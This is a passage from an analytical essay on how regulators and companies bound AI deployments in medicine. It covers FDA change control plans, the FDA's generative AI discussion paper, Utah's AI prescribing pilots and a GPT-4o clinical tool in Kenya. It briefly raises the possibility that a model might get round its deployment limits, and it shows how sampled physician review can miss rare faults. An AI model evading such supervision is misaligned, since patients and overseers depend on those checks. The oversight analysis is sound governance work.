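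The Code deals more directly with capabilities that keep growing. The developer's safety margin must allow for later improvements in what people can get out of the model, much like the "safety buffer" that Davidson and colleagues proposed. The Code does not fix the size of the margin, so the developer has to justify its choice. The developer also runs lighter tests at trigger points it chooses, such as after a certain amount of training or when the model gains new tools. Signing the Code is voluntary. Meta declined, and companies that don't sign have to show in some other way that they comply with the Act.

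### Approving changes to a medical device in advance

American regulators have more experience holding a product to a stated purpose. The US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) distinguishes a device's intended use, which is its general purpose, from its indications for use, which specify the disease or condition and the patients. For example, a program's intended use might be to help doctors read X-rays, and its indications might be suspected wrist fractures in adults.

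These statements bind the manufacturer more than the user. A doctor may generally use the program on a child's wrist, but the manufacturer may not promote it for children without authorisation. According to the Congressional Research Service's *FDA Regulation of AI-Enabled Devices*, the FDA has authorised about 1,450 AI-enabled devices. Most went through a procedure that compares a new device's intended use, technology and test performance with those of a device already legally on the market.

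A manufacturer that significantly changes an authorised device usually has to apply again. This would slow down manufacturers that want to retrain their software regularly, so in 2022 Congress gave the FDA explicit power to approve some changes in advance. The manufacturer submits a predetermined change control plan, whose three parts describe the planned changes, set out how the manufacturer will make and test them, and assess their benefits and risks.

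The maker of the fracture program could, for instance, get approval for a plan to retrain it on images from a new brand of scanner. The plan would state where the images come from, which test the retrained version must pass and what happens if it fails. If the new version passed, the company could release it without another application. The company could not use the plan to turn the program into a cancer detector, because the changes must keep the device within its intended use.

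A change control plan works well when a model's capabilities grow because the manufacturer retrains it for the same job. The plan assumes that the manufacturer can describe the change beforehand and control when it happens. A hospital product that runs on another company's general-purpose model may meet neither condition. The model's developer decides when to update it, and both companies may be unsure exactly what the update will change.

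### The FDA and generative AI

The FDA has not yet settled how to regulate devices built on generative AI. The Congressional Research Service found no sign that the agency had authorised one, although in March 2026 the FDA gave a patient-facing application from the company RecovryAI "breakthrough" status, which speeds up development and review. On 18 August 2026 the agency released a discussion paper with 26 questions for the public. Innolitics' *FDA Releases Generative AI Medical Device Discussion Paper* (2026) points out that the discussion paper proposes no policy changes and does not consider whether its ideas fit the FDA's existing legal powers. Comments closed on 19 October, and a government spokesperson told the trade publication MedTech Dive that the paper would inform future guidance.

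The FDA's discussion paper suggests rating each function of a device on two scales. The first is how independently the function acts, from offering information that does not direct a decision to acting entirely by itself. The second is the consequences of relying on a wrong output, as Covington's *FDA Releases Highly Anticipated Discussion Paper on Generative AI-Enabled Medical Devices* (2026) explains. A program that explains a blood test and one that changes an insulin dose would then get different ratings even if both ran on the same model.

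*FDA seeks feedback on framework for regulating GenAI devices* (Eglovitch, 2026) describes a more unusual, competency-based approach modeled on how clinicians are assessed. Examiners test a new doctor on a sample of possible cases, and more experienced doctors then supervise the new doctor's work. If regulators could do the same with AI, they would not need a complete inventory of its uses.

This works for doctors partly because competence at one task is usually a good guide to competence at closely related ones. This is less true of models, as the GPT-3 models' uneven results on addition showed. Examiners would therefore need a larger and more varied sample for a model than for a doctor, and it is unclear how much larger.

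*Regulating a Moving Target* (Lenz, 2026) reports that the FDA is also asking about master files for foundation models, the general-purpose models on which developers build products. A supplier can already put confidential information in a master file, and device makers can refer the FDA to it without seeing it themselves. A model developer could use one to give the FDA test results that it would not show to customers. This would help the FDA more than the device maker, which would still have to design its controls without reading the file.

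### An AI that prescribes acne treatments

States can also test a narrow deployment under a temporary exemption from their own laws. Bruce (2026), in *Utah approves 1st AI pilot to issue initial prescriptions*, reported one such trial in October. The trial lets software from Nolla Health prescribe for new acne patients. A patient proves their identity, gives consent, fills in a questionnaire and scans their face from five angles. According to ABC News' *Medical company announces program for 'AI-powered prescriptions' in Utah* (2026), the app then produces a treatment plan within 10 to 15 minutes, with a prescription if one is appropriate.

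The trial covers adults only. ASCO AI in Oncology's *Utah Pilot Tests AI-Issued Initial Prescriptions* (2026) reports that the trial also excludes severe acne and oral drugs, and limits the software to choosing from pre-approved treatment pathways.

Supervision loosens in three stages. Physicians approve every prescription for the first 100 patients before it goes out. In the second stage, which runs to about 500 patients, the software prescribes by itself and a physician reviews each case afterwards. In the third, physicians check only a sample. Accounts of the last two stages differ. ASCO AI in Oncology describes daily reviews followed by a weekly sample, while the company, in a post quoted by ABC News, promises reviews "at least weekly" followed by a 10% sample each month. Physicians would also review every case with a side effect or an escalation to a clinician.

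The five levels fill much more easily than they did for the public assistant:

| Level | What the public record shows | What the agreement's main terms and press coverage leave open |
|---|---|---|
| Functional purposes | Treat mild to moderate acne without an office visit; earn subscription income; show the state whether the service is beneficial | Whether federal law requires FDA review |
| Values and priority measures | At least 95% agreement with physicians and no serious adverse events before each new stage; low cost; short waits | How physicians score agreement; how much improvement in the skin counts as success |
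| Purpose-related functions | Identity checks, consent, assessment, prescribing, weekly follow-up, escalation, monthly reports to the state | The exact conditions that trigger escalation |
| Object-related processes | Map the skin from photographs; select an approved pathway; send a prescription | Error rates for different skin tones and lighting; how often the software takes another condition for acne |
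| Physical objects | App, phone camera, topical drugs, pharmacies, clinicians available remotely | Which model the app runs on, and which version |

Most of the entries in the last column are gaps that the company could probably fill, so they don't suggest that the domain has no boundary. An analyst can already derive useful limits from the table. For instance, assessment depends on photographs, so poor lighting could affect the choice of drug, and a designer could make the app reject dark images.

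But it is unclear whether the pilot uses general-purpose AI. Athletech News reports that Nolla's technology was trained on more than a million dermatology cases covering 1,600 conditions. That suggests a specialised system, although a company can also fine-tune a general-purpose model on skin images. The pilot shows how a state can write down the boundary of an AI deployment, but not that such a boundary would contain a general-purpose model.

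### A general-purpose model in a clinic

A deployment in Kenya provides more direct evidence. Penda Health, which runs primary care clinics in Nairobi, worked with OpenAI on AI Consult, a tool that uses the general-purpose model GPT-4o to check clinicians' work. It runs in the background during a visit and alerts the clinician to possible mistakes, and the clinician decides what to do.

*AI-based Clinical Decision Support for Primary Care* (Korom et al., 2025) compared clinicians with and without the tool across 39,849 visits at 15 clinics. Independent physicians rated the quality of care. Clinicians with the tool made 16% fewer diagnostic errors and 13% fewer treatment errors. Penda, the clinic operator, had to work actively to get clinicians to use the tool, so the result reflects the combined effect of the model and the clinics' training and procedures.

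GPT-4o is also the model in the lawsuits over harm to ChatGPT users, though possibly in a different version. In the clinics, it had a definite purpose and professional users, and a person made each decision. This arrangement could work even if the model had undiscovered abilities, because the tool had no way to prescribe a drug. However, the study measured the quality of care and did not look for unusual ways in which the model might get round its limits. It also took place in one organisation, with OpenAI's help.

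### What keeps the boundary in place

Another pilot in Utah helps show which limits are likely to last. Since January 2026, a system from Doctronic has renewed existing prescriptions for chronic conditions. *The First AI Drug Prescriber* (Aaron and Robertson, 2026) lists antidepressants, hormones and anticlotting agents among its drugs, so a mistake could matter more than with an acne cream. The company does not appear to have publicly disclosed which model it uses either.

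| Deployment | Permitted actions | Users | Supervision | Model version |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nolla | Choose an approved topical treatment | Adults in Utah with mild to moderate acne | Approval beforehand, then review afterwards, then a sample | Not stated |
| Doctronic | Renew any of 192 listed drugs, with no changes to treatment | Utah patients who already have a prescription | Live review for 250 patients, then review afterwards for 1,000 | Not stated |
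| AI Consult | Alert a clinician to a possible mistake | Clinicians at 15 clinics | The clinician makes every decision | GPT-4o during the study |

Limits on actions look the most dependable. If Nolla's software really can select only from a fixed list, it can't prescribe a dangerous drug from outside the list, whatever its model has learned. It could still choose badly from the list, for example by giving a cream to someone whose rash is not acne and so delaying the right treatment.

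Doctronic's record is mildly encouraging. According to the law firm Hooper Lundy, incidents early in the pilot ranged from "no risk" to "minor-to-moderate risk" to patients. Those ratings came from comparisons with supervising clinicians' decisions, so harm that the clinicians also missed would not show up.

The legal boundary around each pilot is also fairly firm. The Utah Department of Commerce's *Agreement Between the Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy* (2026) gives Nolla relief from state law for twelve months, and only for the activities in its written proposal. Every party must sign any change to the proposal. Nolla also may not use its terms of service to escape liability for physical harm, which gives it a financial reason to stay within the limits. A drift in purpose like the one that can happen with police incident summaries would breach the agreement, although someone would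 still have to notice it.

The parties can also agree to move the boundary, and some already want to. In KSL's *Utah pilot lets artificial intelligence prescribe acne treatments*, Nolla's chief medical adviser describes hopes to include patients from age 13 and mentions urinary infections and influenza as possible later uses. Michelle Mello, a professor of law and health policy, warns in Stanford Law School's *Utah is experimenting with a new role for AI* that approving one deployment can quickly lead to a much larger role for AI than anyone first planned. Going from acne to influenza would change the purpose, the patients and the drugs, so analysts would have to redo most of the hierarchy.

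It also matters who helps draw the boundary. The Utah Medical Licensing Board (2026) complained in a letter that it had heard of the Doctronic agreement only afterwards. Eleven of its 14 members signed the letter, and Hooper Lundy's *Utah Medical Board Challenges State's Regulatory Sandbox Program* reports that they strongly recommended suspending the pilot. For the acne trial, the state included board members while the plan was still being developed. A state also can't remove every legal uncertainty by agreement. Law professor Sara Gerke notes in an interview with ASCO AI in Oncology that Utah can waive its own rules but not federal ones, and she asks whether Nolla's system is a medical device that needs FDA review.

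Physician review provides some evidence about safety, but small trials can only rule out fairly common problems. If none of 100 patients has a serious adverse event, the true rate could still be about 3%, because at that rate about one in 20 trials of that size would have no such events. With 500 patients, it could still be about 0.6%. This uncertainty is less worrying for acne creams, whose risks doctors already know well, than it would be for anticlotting drugs. Serious problems could also go undetected when the 95% agreement target is met, since it allows five disagreements in every 100 cases and counts a missed skin cancer the same as a matter of taste.

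Sampling would also be slow to reveal a rare fault. Suppose the software issues two harmful prescriptions in a month and physicians review a random 10% of that month's cases. They would have a 19% chance of seeing at least one of the two. Checking every reported side effect should help, but only with harm that patients notice and report.

The model's version is the least visible part of the boundary. The main terms of Nolla's agreement require the company to manage its technology and check the integrity of its software, but they don't specify a model or whether an update counts as a change to the proposal. If the app relies on a rented model, the model's developer could update it after the first 100 patients. The state could then be deciding whether to loosen supervision of the updated system using physicians' approvals of the old one as evidence.
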